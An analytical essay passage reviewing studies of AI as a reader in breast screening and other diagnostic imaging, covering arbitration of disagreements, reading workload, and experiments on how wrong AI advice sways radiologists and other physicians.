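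The cancers that readers disagree about tend to be small but are not harmless. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found that readers at King's College Hospital in London had disagreed about 57 of 670 screen-detected cancers. In 85% of these the abnormality measured 15 mm or less, but the tumour types were much the same as in the other cancers. An audit in Swindon found 132 cancers in five years that only one reader had spotted. Three-quarters were invasive, and 28% of the invasive ones were the highest grade.

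Danish data show how much harder these cases are to judge. According to *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, first readers had a sensitivity of 63.5% and a specificity of 97.7%, so their "recall" verdicts had a likelihood ratio of about 28. Arbitrators had a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 52.5%, which gives a ratio of only 1.9. Arbitrators are probably no worse at reading mammograms, but almost every mammogram they see has already looked suspicious to another reader.

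### Three ways to use the software

What happens to a disagreement depends on the software's role:

- AI can replace the second reader. If it agrees with the human reader, their answer stands, and if not, people arbitrate. (The hybrid confirmation tree, a general rule for combining people and algorithms, has the same structure.)
- AI can sort mammograms by risk, so that one person reads the low-risk ones and two people read the rest. The software has no vote of its own. A reader who disagrees with its score can simply overrule it.
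- AI can contribute at arbitration. Two people read each mammogram as before, and the panel sees the software's result when it discusses a case. A screening programme could also let the software cast the deciding vote, or let it send women to the panel whom both readers had cleared.

A trial run in Birmingham, also among the 2024 abstracts, suggests that giving AI the deciding vote would be risky. For eight months, a program called Mia read mammograms without influencing anyone's care. The human readers recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had cancer. Mia would have cleared 270 of the 416, including 20 with cancer. A "recall" from Mia multiplied the odds of cancer by about 2.9, and a "no recall" divided them by about the same. Those verdicts are useful evidence, but a veto would have missed a quarter of these cancers to spare 250 healthy women further tests. Mia might also do worse on women the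 readers disagreed about, because the 416 include those whom both wanted to recall.

### How disagreements determine the workload

Replacing a reader with AI saves one reading per mammogram but usually creates more disagreements for people to settle. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, worked out this trade-off for 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. If d is the share of images on which the first two readings differ, and one more person settles each difference, then

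human readings per image = 2 + d with two human readers, or 1 + d with AI and one human

For blocked retinal veins, two specialists disagreed on at most 0.3% of images, while the AI and a specialist disagreed on 7.3%. Even so, human readings per image fell from about 2.00 to 1.07. Across the three eye diseases in the study, the reduction was 46–49%.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that arbitrating a mammogram takes 132 seconds on average, while reading one takes 25 seconds. If arbitration takes k times as long as a single reading, the formulas become 2 + kd and 1 + kd. In Sharma and colleagues' study, AI raised the rate of disagreement from 3.3% to 12.3%. At those rates, the workload would fall by 45% if k is 1, 30% if k is 4, and 25% if k is 5. With k at 5, the saving would disappear if AI raised the rate of disagreement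 by 20 percentage points.

### Filling in arbitration that never happened

Sharma and colleagues simulated Mia as a second reader on 275,900 past mammograms from three UK centres and one in Hungary, combining its answer with the original first reader's. When Mia and the first reader disagreed, they used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's opinion, which in those cases was the same as the first reader's.

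This means that whenever two radiologists had agreed and nobody had arbitrated, their decision stood over Mia's. Mia disagreed with the first reader on 12.3% of mammograms, but the two radiologists had disagreed on only 3.3%, so they had agreed with each other in at least 73% of the cases where Mia disagreed with the first reader.

In the simulation, replacing the second reader with AI was "non-inferior" at every site, meaning that any drop in performance stayed within a margin chosen in advance. In the UK centres, the simulated workflow found 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 8.8, with the same recall rate. This is good evidence that the workflow would be safe if arbitrators ignored unsupported AI flags, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI could help arbitrators find more cancers.

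The workflow could probably catch more cancers in practice than it did in the simulation, judging by interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. Mia flagged 111 of the study's 373 interval cancers and the first reader flagged 26, but the simulated workflow caught only 27 of Mia's 111. Sharma and colleagues call their cancer detection results a likely lower bound, and say that only a prospective study can show how real arbitrators would respond to AI.

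### Flags that only the AI raised

The ScreenTrustCAD study, at the Capio Sankt Göran hospital in Stockholm, gave real panels such flags to consider. Two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a flag from any of them sent the woman to a panel. The panels discussed 5,489 women and recalled 1,348. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the shares they recalled:

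| Who had flagged the mammogram | Recalled |
|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% |
| All three | 82.6% |

The panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. But among the women recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more likely to have cancer, Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports. Of the women recalled after both the AI and one radiologist flagged their mammograms, 25% had cancer, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*.

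We cannot conclude from the cancer rate among recalled women that the panels were too hard on the AI. If a panel accepts only the most convincing AI flags, cancer will be common among the women it recalls even if the AI's flags are mostly poor. A fairer comparison would count cancers among all the women each source flagged.

A German study allows something close to this. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women. The radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, but the panel could see them. Subtracting the published totals from one another gives these figures:

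| Who had flagged the mammogram | Discussed | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or both radiologists, not AI | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 (1.2%) |
| AI only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 (1.2%) |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 (76%) | 92 (25%) |

Cases flagged only by the AI and cases flagged only by radiologists were equally likely to result in a cancer diagnosis, but the panel recalled more than twice as large a share of the radiologists' cases. The true cancer rate among the AI's cases may be higher than 1.2%, because the panel sent fewer of them for tests and the study assumed that every woman the panel cleared was free of cancer.

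Two groups with the same number of cancers may not be equally dangerous. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a slow-growing type, while the 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive. A panel that cares most about dangerous cancers might therefore reasonably give radiologists' flags more weight, though with so few cancers the difference could easily be due to chance.

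### Knowing who read first

Panels might discount the AI's flags because they know a machine raised them. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and made the final decision. They saw a first reader's marks, which came at random from either an AI program or one of five other radiologists. In a random half of the cases, they knew whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist.

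Second readers corrected a mistake by the first reader in 19.1% of readings when they knew who had made it, and in 13.6% when they did not. They were also more critical of the AI than of human first readers. When the first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had read first, mostly because second readers removed its false alarms. In Howard's face-matching experiment, by contrast, labels had the same effect whether people were told they came from a computer or a person.

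Some extra suspicion of the AI's flags was justified, because it flagged 28.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists, and caught about the same share of cancers. An AI flag had a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, while a radiologist's had one of about 5.4. The second readers did not fully make up for this difference, and final accuracy was 80.8% after an AI reading and 85.0% after a human one.

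The suspicion also led second readers to dismiss 13 correct flags, all of which seem to have come from the AI. In real screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, they might have dismissed more. The team included at least one researcher from Hera-MI, which makes the software, but the results are not especially favorable to the software. Telling readers where a flag came from seems sensible on this evidence, although laboratory experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions are a better test of overreliance.

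### Real arbitration in London

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had people make the decisions that Sharma and colleagues had to fill in. They used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres and knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months. They compared the original pair of readers with the original first reader plus a Google AI system. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two workflows.

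The final results were almost the same. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. (Sensitivity looks low because it includes cancers that nobody found until years later.) But the figures before and after arbitration were very different:

| When the cancer came to light | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | AI and human, before | AI and human, after |
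|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, a cancer counts as caught if either reader wanted a recall. The AI more than doubled the share of later cancers that at least one reader flagged, but arbitration removed most of that gain.

The arbitrators were still right nearly every time they overruled the AI. They rejected its flags for 2,307 women without cancer and 93 with it. Of those 93 cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 appeared between screenings, and 52 were found at the next one. Recalling all 2,400 women would have meant about 25 unnecessary recalls for each woman with cancer.

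AI also increased the number of arbitrations, by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 36% and 44% at the two centres, assuming an arbitration takes as long as five readings. On that assumption, however, their own counts of readings and arbitrations imply a reduction of only about a third at both centres.

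### When the panel can see nothing

The arbitrators saw boxes that the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but no score or explanation. They often had an older mammogram for comparison, which the AI did not use. If the boxed area looked normal and had not changed in three years, they had an understandable reason to reject the flag.

If a panel recalls a woman only when its members can see the abnormality themselves, it uses the AI's flag to direct their attention but gives the flag no weight as evidence. The panel then misses any cancers that the AI can detect and people can't. In the London study, the AI flagged about 28% of the cancers that were found later and 7% of the women without cancer, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. Among the women whose AI flags the arbitrators rejected, 3.9% had cancer or developed it during follow-up, compared with 1.6% of all women in the study.

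A 3.9% risk may not justify a recall, since around one in five women recalled in the study had cancer. But waiting three years to invite these women back, just like everyone else, is hard to justify. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up or additional imaging as alternatives. They also suggest showing a confidence value for each box, which would help a panel tell strong flags from weak ones if the values were calibrated.

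The AI correctly flagged some women but marked the wrong place. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked only wrong places in 36 of them, both right and wrong places in 20, and only the right place in 24. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located one of them. An arbitrator who rejected a mark on healthy tissue was right about that mark, even if the woman later developed cancer somewhere else.

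A recall would not always have found the cancer either. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that Swiss radiologists had already discussed 26.1% of the interval cancers at a consensus conference and had further investigated 13.5% without finding cancer. When radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms for all the interval cancers, they saw nothing abnormal in 68.9%.

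### Counting the cancers that appear later

If researchers count only the cancers found at screening, a panel can hardly be shown wrong when it disagrees with the AI. A woman whom the panel recalls may have a biopsy that confirms cancer, but a woman whom it clears has no biopsy, so a correct AI flag is counted as a false alarm. The panel's decision therefore helps create the reference standard used to judge it. In the London table, the two human readers have a perfect score before arbitration for cancers found at that screening because a cancer could be counted in that row only if at least one of them had flagged it.

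On that narrow count, the London arbitrators would have wrongly rejected 13 of the AI's flags, but the full follow-up raised the number to 93. The German panel study has the same problem because it did not later follow up the women whom the panel cleared.

Long follow-up can also overstate the AI's performance, because some cancers that appear three years later did not exist at the time of the mammogram. An AI that flags 7% of healthy women would flag about 26 of the 371 later cancers in the London study by chance. The study's AI flagged about 105, so chance could explain roughly a quarter of them. Counting only cancers where the AI marked the right place removes most chance hits and reduces the share of later cancers it caught from about 28% to 15–16%.

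### The MASAI trial

A randomized trial can compare how many cancers appear later in two similar groups without settling who was right about each woman. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with 105,915 women, assigning them either to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection and workload figures below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the interval cancer rates from HealthDay (2026) and the accuracy figures from Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

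| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can take over part of the reading without more cancers being missed. The evidence that AI prevents interval cancers is much weaker, because the 12% reduction, from about 93 cases to 82, was not statistically significant.

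AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, and most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and detecting those also raises the trial's sensitivity figure. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. A drop in cancers found at the next screening round would show that AI had brought diagnoses forward.

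MASAI tested a whole system, so it can't show how much weight a radiologist should give the AI in a particular disagreement. German figures suggest that the right weight depends heavily on the AI's score. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software that tags the least suspicious mammograms as normal and can warn a radiologist about highly suspicious ones. Among 260,739 women screened with its help, radiologists sent 8,032 to a consensus conference despite a "normal" tag, and 20 of them (0.2%) had cancer. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, and 204 of the accepted warnings (19%) led to a cancer diagnosis.

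The tags may also have made radiologists less careful. Among mammograms that the software classified as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the comparison group. But this difference is based on only 45 cancers, and the study did not assign women to the groups at random. Counting the interval cancers among women with a "normal" tag in each group would help show whether the tags led radiologists to miss cancers.

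## Experiments that gave specialists wrong machine advice

The German study of "normal" tags in breast screening could not establish whether the tags had made radiologists careless. Laboratory experiments can test this more directly. Researchers choose cases whose answers they already know, show them to specialists with wrong suggestions attached to some, and compare the specialists' answers with those given alone or with correct advice.

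### What planted errors can measure

Suppose radiologists are right 80% of the time with correct advice and 40% of the time with wrong advice. If they would have been right on 75% of the cases without advice, the wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 35 points. If they would have been right on only 50%, it lowers their accuracy by 10 points, and most of the 40-point gap comes from the benefit of correct advice. Researchers need unaided readings to distinguish these two possibilities, and some of the best-known experiments have none.

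Researchers need plenty of errors to measure their effect, so they often make 30% or more of the suggestions wrong. A good commercial program would make far fewer mistakes, so the drop in overall accuracy in such an experiment is a very poor guide to the drop in practice. The effect of a single error in practice is harder to predict. Participants who notice several mistakes in an hour may become suspicious, whereas a radiologist whose software has been right for months may accept a wrong suggestion without checking it.

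The participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. They may see as many cancers as healthy breasts, unlike in real screening, and no second reader or panel corrects their mistakes. These experiments can therefore show that wrong advice changes specialists' answers, and which conditions make this more likely, but not how often it happens in a clinic.

### Twelve wrong suggestions out of forty

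For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

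| Experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience. Their experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. If only 5% of suggestions had been wrong and everyone had responded as they did in the experiment, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on 77% of mammograms and the very experienced on 80%. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could easily miss how differently the two groups handle wrong suggestions.

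These drops of 37 to 60 points are among the largest in this literature, but not all of the decline is harm. Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without one. A radiologist can also choose the wrong category without missing a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a new AI product, which may differ from how they respond to software they use every day.

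### Cancers that real software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real errors made by a commercial program from Lunit. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with the software, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers chose 14 mammograms in which the software had missed a cancer, 14 in which it had raised a false alarm, 26 in which it had correctly marked cancers, and six that it had correctly cleared.

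On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. A typical reader found ten of them alone but only five or six with the software, a drop of nearly half.

The false alarms had no such effect. Median specificity on those 14 healthy women rose from 21% to 39%, so a typical reader cleared five or six of them with the software and three without it. The software's low scores may have reassured readers about areas that already looked worrying. In an example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on a normal mammogram when they read it without the software. Only two did when they saw the software's three marks, the highest of which scored 35 out of 100. The result also fits what happened in London and Stockholm, where panels dismissed most of the flags that only the AI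 had raised.

Both changes could have another explanation, because every reader worked alone first and with the software second. If readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women even without automation bias. Their results on the 26 cancers that the software marked correctly would help check this. A better design would have half the readers start with the software. The drop in sensitivity is large enough that automation bias probably explains at least part of it, but it seems too early to treat 32 points as the size of the effect.

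### Failing to look, or looking and giving way

A radiologist can miss an abnormality by never examining that part of the image or by examining it without recognising the disease, as *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* explains. Wrong advice could cause either mistake. She may search less carefully because the software marked nothing, or dismiss something suspicious because the software did not mark it. Requiring her to finish her own search before seeing the software's advice might prevent the first mistake but would do much less about the second.

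Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes to find out what changed. On the cancers that the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second with the software and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, fixations lasted an average of 0.54 seconds with the software and 0.56 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues told Hall that lesions went undetected because readers put less effort into searching.

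That may be right, but the change in searching was tiny. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram with no marks, and the difference over that time was less than one fixation. It seems unlikely that this made readers miss nearly half the cancers, unless the missing fixation was usually the one on the cancer. A fixation rate for the whole mammogram cannot show whether it was.

Taib and colleagues also say that readers changed how they searched only when the software was wrong. Readers could not have known when it was wrong, because an unmarked mammogram looks the same whether the software missed a cancer or correctly found nothing. The study had only six correctly cleared mammograms, so it had little chance of detecting a similar change on those.

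Jessie Gommers and colleagues had found a clearer shift in attention a year earlier, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). With AI support, radiologists looked at the lesions for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Total reading time hardly changed, and they were better at detecting cancer. Looking more at the software's marks helps when the marks are right, but leaves less attention for a cancer that the software has not marked. This makes it plausible that radiologists miss some cancers because they fail to look at them, but does not demonstrate it.

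A more direct test would take each cancer that a reader found alone but missed with the software, and compare how long the reader's eyes rested on it in each reading. If they never rested on it with the software, the reader failed to look, but if they rested there as long as before, the reader saw the area and judged it differently.

There is stronger evidence that specialists examine the images themselves and then defer to the machine. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. In half of the changed cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, and they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%). In the other half, they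 gave their own answer first, then changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 readings (34%).

Those 61 changes cannot be due to a failure to search, because the readers had already reached the right answer. The result also casts some doubt on the popular safeguard of having readers record their own impression before they see the AI's. Doing so didn't stop them changing their minds in this experiment, although a written record would let a colleague notice the change afterwards.

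*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports similar deference among pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments of whether the share was above or below 25%, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and abandoning 38 right answers. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

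### Boxes, similar cases and heatmaps

Specialists might find it easier to spot a wrong suggestion if they could see why the software made it, and Pesapane's experiment seems to support this. In a third session, the radiologists also saw heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced the software. They followed wrong advice in 32 of 180 readings when it came first and gave up a correct answer in 31 of 180 when it came second, about half the earlier rate in each case.

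However, every radiologist saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same 200 mammograms twice. A month or more between sessions would reduce the effect of memory but not of practice. The study also had only six readers.

How the researchers made the errors may matter even more. They changed the software's recommendation, but the heatmap presumably still came from the original network. If so, a reader might see a heatmap that fitted the original answer next to the altered category, and the mismatch would be a warning. When a real network makes a mistake, the same mistake is likely to affect its heatmap. Heatmaps might therefore protect readers much less against genuine errors. Repeating the experiment with genuine errors could test this.

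In a larger experiment, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. For some, the AI drew a box around the abnormality, which the researchers called a local explanation. For others, it gave a global explanation by showing similar images from earlier cases. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) gives the physicians' accuracy:

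| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Local (a box) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global (similar images) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The box raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 2.5 when the advice was wrong. On these figures, boxes would improve average accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. But physicians with boxes also decided faster, whether or not the AI was right, which suggests that the boxes made the advice easier to accept but not easier to judge. With either explanation, about three in four physicians answered wrongly after wrong advice.

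In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who received predictions from a systematically biased AI were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% of the time with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. That difference could easily be due to chance. Together with the chest X-ray results, it makes it hard to believe that highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the software's prediction reliably helps clinicians notice its mistakes.

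### Rationales written by language models

A language model's output can include written reasons, which a specialist can check against what she knows. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with CT or MRI scans. Each radiologist was randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes instead of planting any.

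| Output | GPT-4 right | Gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. Their advantage must have come mostly from other sources, including GPT-4 getting one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step.

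Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, and the reasoning group still did better. But when they kept only the cases on which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning group scored 94.0% and the list group 95.8%. With only 20 cases in the full set, the result depends heavily on which ones are counted.

The list of five diagnoses seems to have been the most misleading format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop considering others. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in only seven cases, and these may have been unusually tempting mistakes that radiologists working alone would also have made.

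Better reasoning can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a 2026 study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with help from language models. Higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but multiplied the odds of accepting wrong ones by 1.71. For example, a 40% acceptance rate for wrong suggestions would rise to 53%. In one case, a model misdiagnosed a chest wall tumour as synovial sarcoma and gave a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

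Song's result is more informative than Spitzer's about the effect of good writing on overreliance, because it separates suggestions by both correctness and the quality of the reasons. Goldman had doubts about novices judging experts by their arguments, but a good argument also misled the readers here, who were not novices.

### Physicians outside imaging

Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer written questions alone. The physicians then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines and textbooks, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

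When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if the citations looked irrelevant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one citation seemed to support CORA. However, Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. A physician already inclined to accept CORA's answer might have judged its citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused the change of answer.

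Deferring to CORA was also sensible on these questions. The published counts include 219 cases in which only CORA or only the physician was right at first, and CORA was right in 171 of them. The physicians gave up 17 right answers but rejected 61 correct ones from CORA, so underreliance led to more wrong answers than overreliance did. The 17 mistakes could still be harmful, especially if they concern serious diseases, but a system that taught physicians to resist more could easily lower their accuracy.

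*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial outside imaging in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model reduced accuracy despite training in AI literacy. Such training may help somewhat, but it evidently does not prevent all of these errors.

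*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians copied wholesale from a chatbot called PreA. Some physicians had PreA's help and others did not, and a classifier did little better than guessing at telling the two groups' clinical notes apart. The notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

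This is good evidence about real care, which the laboratory experiments cannot provide, but it does not show what happens when the advice is wrong. If the chatbot made a serious mistake for one patient in 50 and physicians copied every mistake, the two sets of notes would still look almost the same. To detect this copying, the researchers would need to find the chatbot's mistakes and check what the physicians did with each.

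Other trials measure the overall benefit of advice, with right and wrong suggestions mixed together. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave a first or second opinion. Physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. They could have improved on average and still relied far too much on the AI in the cases where it was wrong.

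### Does seniority help?

Expertise gave some protection against wrong suggestions in most of these experiments. When the suggestion was wrong, Dratsch's very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. When the suggested category was too high, they also moved towards it much less. In Song's study, greater expertise multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 0.54, enough to reduce an acceptance rate of 40% to 26%. Readers' confidence in their own answers had a smaller effect, multiplying the odds by 0.80. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

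Pesapane's results are consistent with this but add little evidence. When wrong advice came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%), compared with 18 of 60 (30.0%) for the two most experienced. With so few readers, one unusually trusting junior could account for the difference.

Seniority alone is not enough protection. Taib's readers were experienced and still missed many more of the cancers that the software had not marked. It may be easier for an expert to reject a wrong category or diagnosis, which she can compare with her own knowledge, than to notice a missed cancer on an unmarked mammogram, where she has no suggestion to check. Comparing senior and junior readers on unmarked cancers would test this idea.

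A junior radiologist is not always wrong to follow the machine more often than a senior one does. If he would be right 60% of the time alone and the AI has just been right ten times in a row, he has good reason to defer to it, and a planted error will mislead him however well he reasons. The senior radiologist has better evidence of her own and should give the AI's advice less weight. Good judgment would therefore produce part of the gap between them, and these experiments rarely measure how large that part is.

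### How large the harm is

The published percentages are hard to compare because they use different denominators. The 38 right answers that pathologists abandoned in *Stuck on Suggestions* are 7% of all 560 assessments, but must be a larger share of the assessments where the AI was wrong. The most useful figure is the share of right answers that specialists lose when they receive wrong advice. Four of the studies allow at least a rough estimate of it. The last of these is *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial in which the AI's 120 errors were real mistakes rather than planted by researchers.

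| Study | Suggestions that were wrong | Right answers lost to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, missed cancers only | 47% | 45% |
| AuntMinnieEurope, advice shown second | 30% | at least 34% |
| Chanda and colleagues | about 13% | 35% |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 2% | at least 10% |

Two figures are minimums because some specialists would have been wrong even without the advice, and those cases should not count. By comparison, Howard's face-matching volunteers lost only about 7% of their right answers on pairs of different people when the labels were wrong.

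The lung pathologists may well have lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if rare errors were much more persuasive than common ones. This is mildly reassuring, but their AI's mistakes might have been easy to spot, and 12 harmful cases in one trial are weak evidence. Only an experiment that varied the error rate while keeping the task the same could settle the question.

Whether a specialist does better with software overall depends on how often it is wrong as well as on how she responds. For breast screening,

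change in sensitivity = (1 − m) × gain on marked cancers − m × loss on unmarked cancers

where m is the share of cancers that the software fails to mark. In Taib's test m was 35%, so a loss of 32 points on the unmarked cancers would cancel out any gain of less than about 17 points on the marked ones. If the software missed only 10% of cancers, a gain of about 4 points would be enough to break even. The MASAI trial's radiologists found more cancers with AI support than without it, so they must have gained more than they lost, but its overall figures cannot show how many unmarked cancers they would have found on their own.

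## How people combine a machine's opinion with their own

Experiments with wrong suggestions show that advice can lead a specialist away from a right answer, but they don't measure how much weight she gives to advice in general. Measuring that requires her probability estimates with and without the advice, and an estimate of how much the advice should have changed them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) did this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

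### Radiologists with and without an AI

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford and gave a probability for each of several abnormalities. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of a Vietnamese healthcare group. Each radiologist worked under all four of these conditions, so differences in skill could not easily distort the comparison:

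- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray and the AI's probabilities
- the X-ray and the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results)
- the X-ray, the AI's probabilities and the history.

The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 example cases with its output. Five chest specialists, who had the X-ray and the history, set the reference standard. An abnormality counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

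On the 0.5-to-1 accuracy scale used for the face examiners, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones scored 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy.

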